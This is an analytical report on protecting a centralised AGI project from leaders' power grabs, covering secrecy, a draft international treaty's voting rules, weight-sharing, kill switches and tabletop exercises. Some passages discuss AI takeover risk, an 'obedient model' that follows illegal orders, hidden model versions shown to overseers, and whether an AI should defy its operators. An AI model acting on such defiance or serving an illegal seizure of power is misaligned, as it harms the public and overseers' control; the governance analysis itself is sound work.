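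The argument is strong, but it doesn't justify giving oversight less attention. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project has a 70 per cent chance of staying secure, a 70 per cent chance of controlling its AI and a 50 per cent chance of restraining its leaders, and that these chances are independent. The chance that all three go well is then 24.5 per cent. Raising the chance of security to 80 per cent would lift that to 28 per cent, while raising the chance of restraining the leaders to 60 per cent would lift it to 29.4 per cent. Where effort helps most depends on which part is weakest and how easily people can improve it.

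A supporter of safety first could answer that a takeover by AI would be worse than one by a small group of people. Suppose it would be ten times as bad. A safeguard that made a human takeover five percentage points less likely would then do more harm than good if it made an AI takeover even one point more likely. People who design checks on leaders should take this objection seriously, especially if the checks interfere with monitoring or stop the project from fixing a dangerous model.

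Hadshar and Davidson doubt that misaligned AI is a greater danger than a human coup. They put the chance of catastrophe from misalignment below 10 per cent, but acknowledge that they have not modelled the comparison. The two dangers are connected, because plotters who relied on AI could lose control of it. They could not easily ask other people to monitor it, since most people would oppose the coup.

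Technical success also makes the danger from people worse, because it could produce something like the obedient model. Harris and Harris accept this, and expect that a secure and successful project would leave a handful of people in control of the most powerful technology ever made. They therefore want checks in place from the start, because problems with security, control and oversight could follow one another quickly.

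The order should depend on when each job can be done. Safety testers cannot start until a model exists, and they will have to start again with every new one. Secure data centres take years to build, so that work has to start early. A charter is easiest to change before launch, so the power red team should do most of its work then. It would mainly need lawyers, former officials and people who know how institutions fail, few of whom could work on the model's safety training instead. If the security team warned that a rival could steal the weights on the first day, the government should delay the launch even if the charter were perfect.

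### Secrecy

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that a secret project would be worse on both counts. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), he predicts that the first developer of AGI would try to hide it for months while using it to build more powerful systems. A few dozen people would be responsible for checking whether the AI could be trusted. Company leaders and some White House officials would decide which of that group's worries to take seriously.

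If that small group made a mistake, hardly anyone outside could correct it. If the AI turned out to be controllable, the same group would control it. They might not start out wanting to seize power, but Kokotajlo thinks they could be tempted. For example, they might fear being put on trial for reckless decisions they made during the project, and ask the AI how to avoid a trial.

He also explains why developers would tell the president. If an employee revealed a project the White House didn't know about, the president might shut it down, but a president already involved would be more likely to see the employee as a traitor. So a clause requiring the project to keep the president informed, which looks like a safeguard, could leave whistleblowers worse off unless the legislature was informed too.

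Kokotajlo used to believe that openness would set off a dangerous race. He now thinks that rivals are already racing about as hard as they can and would learn about breakthroughs through spying. He points out that the Manhattan Project was kept secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. This is only one example, and publishing a breakthrough might still persuade a hesitant rival to spend more.

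Under his proposal, the project would keep its weights away from terrorists but tell the public what its best systems could do and why it believed they were safe. At least 10,000 outside researchers would get closely monitored access to the models the project used internally. Employees could criticise the safety case in public without asking permission. He estimates that this would bring ten to 1,000 times as much brainpower to examining the safety case and looking for misalignment.

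This would be a good way to expose the obedient model. Among thousands of researchers, somebody would surely test what it does when the president orders something illegal, and publish the result. But they would need access to the same version the president uses. Otherwise, a project could show outsiders a model that puts the law first and keep a different one for the president.

One commenter objected that power would still belong to whoever set the AI's goals, however much the public knew. If the developers tried to let the public decide, the government could take over and manipulate the process. Openness isn't enough by itself, but it would give a legislature, a court or a rival party time to act while the leader still needed their cooperation.

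Harris and Harris want the project to tightly restrict access to sensitive information, but they do not want to hide it completely. They think China would notice the project's enormous energy use anyway, and they want overseers to talk directly to researchers instead of hearing only from managers. They disagree with Kokotajlo mainly about how much the public should learn of the project's capabilities and decisions.

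A power red team could go through the charter's secrecy clauses and ask what a rival would gain from each kind of information, and what the legislature would lose without it. A rival would gain enormously from the model's weights, and legislators don't need their own copies. The rules on whose orders the model follows would help a rival very little, but a legislature that couldn't read them wouldn't know whether it was paying for the obedient model. Reports of security weaknesses are harder to classify, because overseers need them and a thief would too.

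### Safeguards that help with both, and some that conflict

Requiring several people to approve changes to training would help against both dangers, because it would make tampering harder for a spy, an engineer, a director or a misaligned AI. Kwon and colleagues want these restrictions to cover executives. Anthropic's policy, as Zvi Mowshowitz describes it in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, recommends that the industry protect itself against insiders, including the chief executive. For a government-run project, the equivalent rule would also have to cover the president.

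Harris and Harris suggest that nobody should use a highly persuasive model alone, in case it manipulates them. The same rule would have denied Dr Reeves the private adviser that helped him in Forethought's scenario. It would work less well if he could choose the second person, so that person should come from outside his chain of command.

They also suggest an exercise in which red-teamers use the project's own models to deceive some of its staff about something important, to test how persuasive the models are and whether the institution notices. A power red team could add a version in which the false claim comes from the director, to see whether anyone feels able to check it.

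Direct contact between overseers and researchers would also serve both aims. A researcher could report that a model had behaved strangely or that a minister had asked for a private copy. But the AI control ombudsman that Harris and Harris describe would report directly to the project's leadership, which is a quick way to get a technical danger fixed but works poorly when the report is about the leader. The charter could require the ombudsman to send warnings to an outside body at the same time.

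Some conflicts would remain. Limiting access to as few people as possible protects the weights from theft, but it also leaves fewer people who might refuse to help with a coup. Letting overseers examine the model without the project's supervision makes abuse harder to hide, but each overseer is another person a foreign spy could recruit. The project could let overseers run tests and read logs inside its own secure building, without taking the weights away, but this would help only if the director could not keep them out.

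The hardest conflict is over whether the model should resist the project's leaders. Kokotajlo asks whether an AI should defy its instructions and alert the public if the people in charge appear to be corrupt. This might stop a coup, but it would mean trusting the AI to decide when its operators had lost the right to give orders, and a misaligned or mistaken AI could use the same freedom against honest operators.

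A more cautious rule would let the model refuse to help with a clearly illegal order but forbid it to sabotage systems, deceive its operators or resist being switched off. Under this rule, the obedient model would fail a power test as soon as it agreed to take over the army's communications. If a model passed, the president would need people to do the work, unless he could have the model retrained first.

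## A worked test of a draft treaty for an international project

William MacAskill's draft treaty is detailed enough to attack clause by clause, unlike most proposals for an international project. Forethought published the plain-English draft on 26 January 2026 as an appendix to his note arguing for a project run by democracies. MacAskill is sure that many of the details are wrong and includes them so that people can criticise them, which makes the draft good to practise on. A power red team would eventually test all of it with something like the earlier test sheet, but counting the votes is enough to reveal several weaknesses.

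### The terms

MacAskill calls the organisation "Intelsat for AGI", after the satellite body. Its nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence with one another, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which supply essential parts of the chip industry. Members could not train a model using more than 10^27 calculations without the organisation's approval. The organisation would hire one or more companies to build AGI, and half its computing power would be in the United States.

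The US gets 52 per cent of the equity and the other eight founders share 15 per cent. Another 10 per cent is for countries "in good standing", meaning those that have neither trained large models without permission nor attacked a member. The organisation sells the remaining 23 per cent in stages to later members, including companies. Voting power is proportional to equity, except that companies and individuals who buy shares cannot vote.

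Most decisions need a simple majority, but the major decisions listed in the treaty need two-thirds. These include choosing the company, setting limits on the model's constitution (the written rules it learns to follow), deploying a model, releasing its weights, and enforcing or amending the treaty. MacAskill suggests, for example, that the limits on the constitution should prevent the AI from being loyal to any single country or person, so it matters a great deal who can change those limits.

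The main note also contains three safeguards against the US. Major decisions need the consent of two-thirds of the founders, the founders hold the model weights in encrypted parts, and the data centres have kill switches. MacAskill left all three out of the treaty text in the appendix, so a government that copied only the appendix would get a much weaker charter than he recommends.

### Counting the votes

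MacAskill does not work through the votes, so the figures here are calculated from his percentages, with each per cent of equity counted as one point.

The US has 52 points to everyone else's 48, so it wins every ordinary vote alone. It can also block any major decision, because those need two-thirds of the points. To pass a major decision, it needs another 14.7 points. The eight other founders have 15 points in total, so the US and all eight together can pass one with a third of a point to spare.

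This assumes that every point carries a vote. The treaty doesn't specify whether two-thirds means two-thirds of all equity or only of voting equity. If only voting equity counts, the US share of the vote rises whenever a company buys points that a country might have bought. Once companies hold 22 points, only 78 voting points remain, and the 52 points held by the US are exactly two-thirds of them. The US could then pass any major decision by itself.

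| Who votes | Voting points | US share | US and other founders | Can the US pass a major decision alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every point | 100 | 52.0% | 67.0% | No |
| Everyone except companies holding 22 points | 78 | 66.7% | 85.9% | Yes, exactly |
| Founders and countries in good standing, before any sale | 77 | 67.5% | 87.0% | Yes |
| Founders and countries that bought all 23 points | 90 | 57.8% | 74.4% | No |
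| Founders only | 67 | 77.6% | 100% | Yes |

The danger is greatest at launch. The organisation has not yet sold any of the 23 points, so on this reading the US starts with 67.5 per cent of the votes. It could choose the company, write the limits on the constitution and amend the treaty before any later member joined. If countries then bought more than one point, the US would lose its two-thirds majority, but the amendments would stand. The US could also delay this loss, because the timing and terms of share sales are not on the list of major decisions. A simple majority could therefore offer the first shares to American technology companies.

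The drafters could fix this by requiring two-thirds of all 100 points, including unsold points and points whose holders cannot vote, but this would risk deadlock. At launch, if the countries in good standing had no votes, any founder with more than a third of a point could block a major decision. If companies later held all 23 points, members with 10.4 points could block one.

The consent rule from the main note is probably a better fix. Two-thirds of nine founders is six, so the US would always need five others, whoever had bought the shares. Restoring the rule takes one sentence, and its author already supports it. But any four founders could then block a deployment, and four founders other than the US would hold only 7.5 per cent of the equity if the 15 points were shared equally. A red team should also ask how free the founders are to refuse. The US and its four closest intelligence partners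 are five of the nine founders, so with their support the US would need only one more, and Germany, Japan and South Korea all host American troops.

MacAskill could have borrowed a rule from Intelsat. Under its 1964 treaty, reprinted in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), fourteen kinds of decision could pass only if the votes in favour exceeded the largest member's votes by at least 12.5 points. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that the US began with about 60 per cent of the votes and still needed allies. A similar margin in the AGI treaty would mean that the US still needed allies however large its share became.

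The drawback of Intelsat's rule was again delay, so the negotiators softened it. If members could not agree within 60 days on certain budgets, contracts or launches, the required margin fell to 8.5 points. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly that, so the US could go ahead without any European support. A similar clause in an AI treaty would give the US a good reason to wait out the 60 days.

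Smaller founders might not get a seat on the board, because only countries with more than 1 per cent of the investment have one. If the eight founders divided their 15 points in proportion to the size of their economies, New Zealand would get about 0.2 and the Netherlands probably just under one, even though the Netherlands is home to ASML, whose machines the chip industry depends on. Intelsat let small members pool their shares and send one representative. The treaty could easily do the same, though pooled members would have to agree on how to vote.

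A worse problem is that the US could use its 52 points to block any penalty for breaking the treaty, because enforcement is a major decision and nothing in the draft stops an accused member from voting on its own case. Intelsat's permanent agreement (1971) let an assembly with one vote per state decide, by a two-thirds majority, to treat a member in breach as having left the organisation. Copying this rule would let countries that had paid for much less of the project expel the US, and expelling it wouldn't recover the data centres in Texas.

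### What the list of major decisions leaves out

Deploying a model needs a two-thirds vote, but MacAskill does not define deployment. If it means releasing a model to customers, an ordinary vote would be enough to let the project's managers use an unreleased model for months to automate research, find weaknesses in other countries' networks or advise the president. The fictional Dr Reeves's private adviser was an unreleased model of this kind.

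The treaty could define deployment as any use beyond safety testing, including use by staff and governments. But board members could not vote on every experiment, so they would have to approve broad categories of use, and a manager would look for a category loose enough to cover what they wanted to do. Even then, a slow vote could delay the use of a model that the project needed for testing its own defences.

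The draft treaty also lacks a rule for choosing managers. The members choose the company by a two-thirds vote, but the American majority could appoint the project's director, its head of security and the people who read the logs. Intelsat's 1971 agreement usefully required the assembly of states to confirm the board's choice of director general. The AGI treaty could adopt a similar rule, though a post would occasionally be left empty. The treaty would also need to limit how long an acting director could serve, or the majority could avoid confirmation by never making a permanent appointment.

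Granting an exception to the training ban also appears to be an ordinary decision, so the US could approve a large training run for its own military and refuse one to Japan. The country training the model must accept checks to confirm that the model can't meaningfully automate AI research, but the treaty doesn't specify who carries them out. The organisation can also change the 10^27 threshold. Adding exceptions and threshold changes to the list of major decisions would prevent this, but an outdated threshold could stay in force while members argued.

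The draft has a less obvious gap in how the interim arrangements end. Members must agree permanent terms within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. If it is unclear whether AGI has arrived, an expert committee decides, but the draft has no rule for choosing the experts. A majority that liked the interim terms could appoint experts who doubt that AGI has arrived, and so keep those terms until 2045. Requiring six founders to approve the committee would help, though they might fail to agree on one.

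Intelsat shows that this kind of delay is realistic. Its members aimed to have permanent arrangements by January 1970, but these only took effect in February 1973. The old terms continued until then, and Forethought notes that American negotiators had wanted to keep them for as long as possible. The US eventually accepted a 40 per cent cap on its vote. But everyone had expected its technical lead to shrink, whereas a country in control of AGI might expect its lead to grow.

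Finally, somebody has to decide whether a disputed question is major. If an ordinary vote settles it, the US can call almost anything ordinary. Intelsat later reversed the default by requiring every substantive decision to have the support of either at least four governors with two-thirds of the votes, or all but three governors, however many votes they held. The chairman decided which questions were substantive, and two-thirds of the governors could overrule him.

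That default would cover most of these omissions at once, but it would change the basic bargain. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes the core idea as giving allies real influence over a few decisions while the US runs the project day to day. *Voting Rules in International Organizations* attributes many disputes over voting to this same difficulty of making decisions efficiently while protecting members' interests. A longer list of major decisions is clumsier than a reversed default, but it would preserve more of MacAskill's compromise.

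### Dividing the weights

Votes matter less if the host country can simply take the model. MacAskill therefore wants each founder to hold part of the encrypted weights, so that nobody can decrypt them unless two-thirds of the founders agree. A footnote in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter version of his note, suggests a method called Shamir's secret sharing. The project would probably encrypt the weights with a key, which is a long random number, and divide only the key.

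In a small version with three holders, any two can recover the secret, which in this example is 7. A straight line starts at 7 on the vertical axis and rises by a randomly chosen amount, say 3, with each step to the right. After one, two and three steps the line is at 10, 13 and 16, and each holder gets one of those points. Any two holders can draw the line and follow it back to 7. A holder acting alone can't work out the secret, because lines through a single point can start anywhere.

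For six holders out of nine, the straight line becomes a curve, *f*(*x*) = *s* + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*² + … + *a*₅*x*⁵, where *s* is the secret and the other five numbers are random. Each founder gets one point on it. Six points fix all six unknown numbers, while five points leave every possible secret equally likely. (This last part holds only if the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large prime number. With ordinary whole numbers, a share can give away hints.)

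Under this scheme, the US and four loyal allies would learn nothing from their five shares. But six other founders could decrypt the weights without the US, even though they could never outvote it on a major decision. American negotiators would probably ask for a share required for every decryption, which would also let the US stop the other founders from using the model.

A more basic limit is that the method protects a secret only while the secret is in pieces. Whoever creates the key could keep a copy, unless the founders generate it jointly. More importantly, chips need the actual weights to run a model. A model in service might run all day for months, so the founders would agree once, and a complete copy would then sit in the memory of machines that American police could reach. The host could also have copied the weights during training. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*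 (2025) notes that training a large model takes many teams and leaves many people with access to its weights.

So dividing the key protects backups and retired models fairly well, but it does little to protect the model a plotter would most want. One fix is to run that model inside a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the owner should not be able to read. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a trial by the non-profit OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, in which an enclave held both a model and a set of biology questions. The enclave would have kept the model secret from the institute and the questions secret from the company. The evaluation took less than two hours, but the model was GPT-2, which is tiny by current standards and already public. An enclave would also be much harder to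 trust if a hostile government had the hardware in its own building and years to work on it.

*Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) describes another approach, in which the weights are never assembled. Different participants run different layers of a model and pass the results along. Every so often, neighbouring participants alter their weights with a random mathematical transformation and its inverse. The two cancel out, so the model behaves as before, but pieces that a thief collects at different times no longer fit together.

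On models with about half a billion and one billion parameters, 10,000 of these changes made almost no difference to performance. A change every 30 seconds slowed the running model by about 3 per cent. Retraining mismatched pieces until they worked together took at least 60 per cent of the data needed to train a model from scratch. These results are encouraging, though frontier models are far larger.

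Long and colleagues assume, however, that any attacker controls only a small fraction of the machines. The US would host half of them. Suppose a model has ten stages, with four copies of each on randomly chosen machines. The US would then have about a 94 per cent chance of hosting at least one copy of a given stage, and about a 52 per cent chance of hosting all ten stages at the same moment, and pieces from the same moment fit together.

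The founders could reserve some stages for machines outside the US. The model would run more slowly, because data would have to cross an ocean and back for each piece of text it produced. Training would slow down even more. Any country that held all the copies of a stage could also stop the model by switching off its own machines.

### Who holds the kill switch

MacAskill wants the leaders of all the founding members to have access to kill switches in case the US takes full control of the data centres after creating AGI. He does not specify whether one leader could use them alone or several would have to agree, and the two versions fail in different ways.

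If any leader can act alone, the project can be no more reliable than the least reliable of the nine governments. Suppose each has a 2 per cent chance per year of using the switch wrongly, because of a false alarm, a hacked system or a wish to extract money from the others. The chance that at least one does so would be about 17 per cent a year. Requiring three leaders to act together would reduce this to less than 0.1 per cent if their mistakes were independent. But three leaders would take longer to agree, and the US could prevent a shutdown by delaying or frightening fewer leaders. If all nine had to agree, the US could veto its own shutdown.

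The switches are meant to guard against an American takeover, but the US, as host country, could also use them to carry one out. In a red-team exercise, the player acting as president might send engineers into the American data centres at night to disconnect the switches there, then use his own access to shut down the centres abroad. The US would then have all the project's working computers.

Designing the chips to stop by default would make this harder. They could be set to run only while at least six founders renewed permission every few hours, so cutting the cable would turn them off. This would also cause outages. A damaged undersea cable might interrupt a hospital's service, so essential services would need a backup model, which its owner could misuse. None of these designs would stop someone from running weights already copied to an ordinary commercial data centre.

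MacAskill thinks the US might well reject kill switches. In a footnote, Forethought offers a milder version, suggested by Lukas Finnveden, in which each founding country owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own. This limits the damage one reckless government could do, but it also weakens the protection. If the allies owned half the chips and destroyed them, the US would lose its partners but keep the other half. The threat would work only if losing that computing power would let a rival catch up or stop the US from carrying out its plan in time.

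Before launch, the red team could test any of these designs on a data centre with no valuable model in it. The American hosts would try to keep a harmless program running while the other founders tried to stop it. The drill would be expensive and would show each side how the other planned to cheat. But if the hosts succeeded, the founders should not count the kill switch as a safeguard.

### Would the United States sign a stricter treaty?

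MacAskill has become less sure that he wants an international project at all. He now thinks it more likely that AI's ability to improve its own software will have fairly modest effects, and that ordinary commercial incentives will lead companies to solve alignment. Both would weaken the case for a monopoly that can pause development. He also worries about bureaucracy and bad decisions, and does not plan to continue this line of research.

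He argues that generous terms for the US may be better than the alternative, a purely American project in which the US has every vote. He hopes the US would join an international project to share the costs, attract foreign researchers and secure its supply of chips, and he thinks modest demands make this more likely. Each repair adds to those demands. If the founders insisted on all the repairs, American negotiators might walk away, and the allies would have no influence over any part of the project, including its constitution.

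This argument has some historical support. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026) cites the International Seabed Authority, which oversees deep-sea mining and failed to bring in the US without weighted voting. The overview is a rough note based partly on conversations with language models, so this example is weak evidence. Intelsat is evidence against the argument, since the US accepted limits on its vote even though it could have built the satellites alone. The US did so largely for a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union, and it might want more than that in return for sharing control of AGI.

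But a weak treaty could be worse than none. The allies would have given up their own frontier training and helped supply the chips in exchange for checks that the US could remove on launch day. Without the treaty, they could still threaten to withhold the chipmaking machines. They should therefore insist most on the consent rule and the definition of deployment, since the US would give up little by accepting these if it means to keep its promises. The kill switches are harder to justify as a condition of signing, because the US would probably resist them most and might be able to disconnect them anyway.

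## What earlier exercises on power grabs and AI crises have shown

Arithmetic exposed several weaknesses in MacAskill's draft treaty, but it can't show whether a general would carry out a doubtful order or how long a court would take to stop him. The usual way to study such questions is a tabletop exercise, in which participants play the people and institutions involved in a crisis. There is no public record of one that tested the charter of a centralised AI project. The nearest evidence comes from American exercises about presidents who abuse their power and from a few newer exercises about AI.

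### The 2020 election games

Rosa Brooks, a law professor and former Pentagon official, and the historian Nils Gilman started the Transition Integrity Project in late 2019. They feared that President Trump would manipulate or ignore the coming election. In June 2020 they ran four games with 67 players, including former governors, campaign staff and journalists, as they explain in the Transition Integrity Project's *Preventing a Disrupted Presidential Election and Transition* (2020).

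Seven small teams played the roles of the two campaigns, each party's elected officials, the federal government, the media and the public. A team could try any move. The other teams argued about whether the move would work, umpires judged the arguments, and a dice roll added some chance.

Each game began with a different election result. When Biden won clearly, Trump's team soon stopped contesting the result and concentrated on pardons and business deals. When Biden won narrowly, four Republican senators eventually recognised his victory. The game with an unclear result ended with both men claiming to be commander-in-chief, as did the game in which Trump won the Electoral College but lost the popular vote by five points. In that last game, Biden's team withdrew his concession and encouraged western states to secede unless Republicans agreed to constitutional reforms.

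The organisers concluded that a president has a huge advantage if he doesn't mind a court ruling against him later. Republican officials and political appointees rarely restrained him in the games. The military refused to support him, but the organisers suspected that the players were copying the caution real generals had shown a few weeks earlier, after the authorities cleared protesters from Lafayette Square in Washington. The organisers also had too few players from state governments to judge whether real legislatures would send rival electors to Washington.

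Trump did dispute his defeat, and on 6 January 2021 his supporters stormed the Capitol. The next day, Brooks told GBH (2021), a Boston public broadcaster, that anyone who thought it couldn't happen in America was wrong. Five months before the attack, the project's report had warned that federal law gave Congress little guidance for its 6 January joint session, although the report focused mainly on rival electors rather than a mob. Congress did not close this gap until December 2022, when it rewrote the law.

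It is harder to credit the games with forecasting that Trump would contest a loss. He had already refused to promise to accept the result, and the organisers cited this as evidence. A careful newspaper reader could have made the same forecast without running a game.

### The 2024 games about a second term

Four years later, Brooks and Gilman worked with the journalist Barton Gellman on a larger series, hosted by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University. The Brennan Center's *The Democracy Futures Project* reports 175 participants across five exercises in May and June 2024. About 35 people played each game, many of them in roles similar to jobs they had held.

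All five games assumed that Trump had won. Republicans or former Republicans played the president, and the organisers told them to rely on what he had publicly promised. The president's team faced a team of opponents, and a nonaligned group included judges. Two games allowed any kind of move, while the other three focused on immigration, the domestic use of troops, and the president's powers to regulate, investigate and prosecute.

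In the troops game, according to Gellman's account for the Brennan Center, the president invoked the Insurrection Act and called up the National Guard in all 50 states. The act lets a president use the armed forces against unrest inside the country. A judge dismissed the opponents' lawsuit because courts have left that decision to the president. The House of Representatives tried to cut off funding, but the attorney general found money elsewhere in the budget.

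More resistance came from people who never openly disobeyed. A governor allied with the president objected because the call-up would take away his police officers, firefighters and paramedics. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff asked what the mission was and when soldiers could use force. The president fired him, and then another general who tried to turn the president's demands into a proper military order. But the delays and objections persuaded the president to drop the full national call-up, and military leaders steered him away from lethal measures.

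In two of the five games, the president's team overwhelmed its opponents by taking many actions at once. It fired inspectors general, investigated political enemies and refused to spend money that Congress had approved. Career prosecutors who objected resigned or lost their jobs, and the attorney general found replacements.

Brooks adds in *Democracy Will Suffer a Relatively Quiet Death. We Simulated It* (The Bulwark) that an attempt to detain millions of migrants failed for lack of money and buildings. None of the games ended in mass violence. She concludes that people should worry a little less about soldiers suppressing protests on a massive scale and more about officials quietly intimidating critics with audits and investigations.

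The players also found questions that nobody could answer, which is probably the most useful result for a power red team. Nobody knew whether city police could stop federal marshals from rounding up people who couldn't prove their legal status, or what would happen if a governor sent his National Guard into a neighbouring state that didn't want it. Nobody had a good answer to what should happen if the president defied a court.

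### Moves that happened and moves that did not

| Move in the games | What happened later |
|---|---|
| 2020: Trump alleges fraud and refuses to accept a loss | He did |
| 2020: State legislatures send rival electors | No legislature did, but groups of Republicans in seven states signed their own certificates |
| 2020: Vice-President Mike Pence chooses which electors to count | Trump pressed him to, and he refused |
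| 2020: Trump uses the Insurrection Act to send troops into cities | He did not |
| 2024: The president dismisses inspectors general | Trump did so in January 2025 |
| 2024: The president pardons the Capitol rioters | Trump pardoned most of them on his first day back in office |
| 2024: The president invokes the Insurrection Act | Trump repeatedly threatened to, but had not done so by mid-October 2026 |
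| 2024: Courts largely let the president act | Courts blocked several troop deployments, which he had ordered under a different law |

A move made in an exercise may have been a reasonable guess even if it never happened in reality. Trump never called up troops to contest the 2020 result, but Votebeat's *Trump regrets not calling up troops after the 2020 election* (2026) reports that he later wished he had.

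Real courts did better in 2025 than the courts in the 2024 games. After Trump sent Marines and National Guard members to Los Angeles that year, a judge found the deployment unlawful, and the last troops left in December after a court order, according to the watchdog group American Oversight. In October, Trump called up Guard members from Illinois and Texas to deploy in and around Chicago. A judge blocked the deployment within days, and the Supreme Court refused to lift the block just before Christmas, according to CBS News' *President Trump threatened to use the Insurrection Act in Chicago and Illinois*. Other deployments continued under different laws, according to Brookings.

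However, the judge in the troops game was ruling on the Insurrection Act, which gives a president much more freedom. Trump still hadn't ruled out using it around the November midterm elections (Mancini, 2026, *President Trump Not Ruling Out Invoking the Insurrection Act Around the Midterms*). An article in Lawfare had argued in June that he was more likely to use it because he could no longer use the other law. The game's pessimism about the Act could therefore still prove correct.

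The Chicago case also raised a question similar to one that had stumped the players. Trump, rather than the governor of Texas, ordered the Texan troops into a state that didn't want them, but Illinois still had to find a legal answer almost immediately. If a governor's lawyers had read about the games, they would have had more than a year to prepare one.

The president in the 2024 games didn't get everything he wanted, and the reason may be the most worrying part of the games for a centralised AI project. Gellman reassures readers that no president could find enough loyal and experienced people to fill the thousands of posts needed to carry out his plans. Capable AI could fill many of them. It wouldn't worry about losing firefighters, and it might not ask what the mission was unless someone had trained it to.

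A power red team could test this by playing the troops game twice, once with people in every post and once with AI models replacing the staff officers, budget officials and investigators and following the rules in the draft charter. The red team would compare how long the president took to get an order carried out and how many people had a chance to object. It should also test power grabs that don't rely on the army. Brooks argued in 2025 that recent technology has given leaders ways to coerce people without soldiers, so a game built around generals could miss an easier way to take power.

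### Were the exercises partisan?

In September 2020 the conservative group Judicial Watch published *The Militant Left's Plan to Disrupt the 2020 Presidential Election*, which accused the first project of planning to seize power. Michael Anton, a former Trump official, made a similar charge in The American Mind. His article, *From Death Threats to Lies*, said the project's report promised a "street fight" if Biden lost. The phrase actually comes from the report's advice to anyone preparing for a disputed election, which warned against relying on courts alone. But the same advice called for mass protests led by large progressive groups, so Anton had some reason to think the organisers had taken a side.

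The accusation spread quickly, and some participants received threats. Bill Kristol, a conservative writer who had played Trump in the exercise, answered in Talking Points Memo's *How The Right Branded A Mock Election Exercise As A Dry Run* that anyone trying to corrupt an election needs allies to attack the people warning about it. Others pointed out that plotters don't usually tell dozens of reporters their plans.

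RealClearPolicy's *Sleepwalking into Secession* (2020) makes the milder and more persuasive complaint that the project focused obsessively on Trump refusing to accept defeat. The organisers had already written in their report that they took no position on how people should vote and had included both parties. They aimed most of their recommendations at Trump because they thought the main threat came from him. They had also let Biden's team behave badly, and critics then treated its secession threat as evidence of a real plan.

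The Brennan Center called its 2024 games nonpartisan too, and Gellman mentions that some of his colleagues were planning for a Democratic victory. But one participant wrote in The New Republic's *Here's How President Trump Would Run Roughshod Over Our Democracy* that the core conclusion was to get out the vote for Kamala Harris and the Democrats. The Democracy Funders Network (2024) also advertised a discussion with the organisers about what donors should do. Both facts would give a president an easy excuse to ignore the findings, though neither makes them wrong.

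Conservatives ran their own version in June 2024. *Anticipating Election Disruptions to Ensure a Safe Transition of Presidential Power* (Ellwanger, Howell and DeVore, 2024) describes two online games in which one side played the Biden administration and its allies and the other tried to limit Biden to one term. It concludes that Biden was very well placed to hold the White House by force if he lost. The exercise's leader went further in The Federalist (2024), where the headline was that Biden would likely cling to office.

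A column in the Los Angeles Times (2025) points out that Biden left the race in July 2024, his party lost, and he gave Trump a smooth transition. The Heritage Foundation, whose staff helped organise the exercise, says the exercise was meant to identify risks and made no predictions. That fairly describes what a game can do, but it doesn't fit the headline.

Each group of organisers found the danger it had worried about beforehand, which suggests that the results depend heavily on the choice of villain. But the groups agreed that a sitting president who controls the executive branch is the person best able to block a transfer of power. A finding is easier to trust when political opponents reach it separately. A power red team could have the government's supporters and critics test the same charter in separate games, each with a president from the other party, and begin with the weaknesses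 that both groups found.

### Exercises about an AI crisis

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on three sessions with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. The research institute RAND Europe developed the sessions with UK AISI and Mila, an AI institute in Quebec. In each session, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet ministers during a crisis over FlowGPT, a fictional frontier model whose developer had the government's public support and funding. Criminals were using the model for large-scale cyberattacks.

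The ministers spent time arguing about whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis, because nobody had agreed a threshold in advance. They also couldn't assess the model independently, so they had to rely on what the developer chose to tell them. Acting against the developer would have meant admitting their own mistake and damaging a company they regarded as a national asset.

In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable model that had few safeguards and that anyone could download. The ministers then lost most of the influence they had gained by funding FlowGPT. International talks moved too slowly to help. Afterwards, participants wanted agreed thresholds, their own technical experts, and funding or purchasing terms that would require developers to share information.

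The opponents in this exercise were criminals, so it offers little evidence about a minister who wants to misuse the model himself. But it shows that ministers can find it hard to act against a developer they have backed, even when they have no wish to abuse its work. The conflict of interest would probably be worse in a centralised project, because the government would be running the developer and would have no domestic alternative. A power red team could keep the cabinet and the model but replace the criminals with an interior minister who is secretly using FlowGPT to investigate the opposition. The other ministers would have to notice this and then decide whether to suspend a system they all depended on.

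Two other role-playing exercises deal more directly with who controls advanced AI. In Intelligence Rising, players run governments and AI companies during a race to develop it. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used tabletop exercises while writing *AI 2027*, its scenario about such a race. Such exercises are good for exploring how governments and companies might come to merge their efforts. To test a charter, organisers would need to give players its text and let them try to get round particular clauses.

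### AI as the opponent

If each of the 175 participants played for six hours, the Brennan Center's games took more than 1,000 hours of their time and produced only five stories. An AI opponent could play far more often, and two recent exercises give some idea of how well it might play.

*Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a wargame that George Mason University's National Security Institute ran in November 2025. Fifteen defence attachés and other military representatives played NATO, and ChatGPT 4.0, which was already an old model, played Russia. The crisis began when Russia anchored a drilling platform in Norwegian waters near Svalbard. On each of the five turns, the model had to weigh Russia's priorities, the influence of different Russian institutions and the risk of escalation before choosing one national response.

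The attachés and outside experts on Russia found much of the model's play realistic. When Norway tried to inspect the platform, the model blocked the approach with armed coast guard ships, protested at the United Nations, banned Arctic oil exports and staged footage that made Norway look like the aggressor. It also invented a baseless legal justification for the platform that was plausible enough to start an argument among the allies. Someone planning a power grab would want the same skill, since a bad legal argument can keep officials obedient for a few critical hours.

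The experts mainly criticised the model for being too rational. It made no nuclear threats and never took a wildly disproportionate risk. This was partly because the designers' instructions penalised escalation and included no profile of Vladimir Putin's personality. The model also explained its choices poorly and kept up the pressure in much the same way whatever NATO did.

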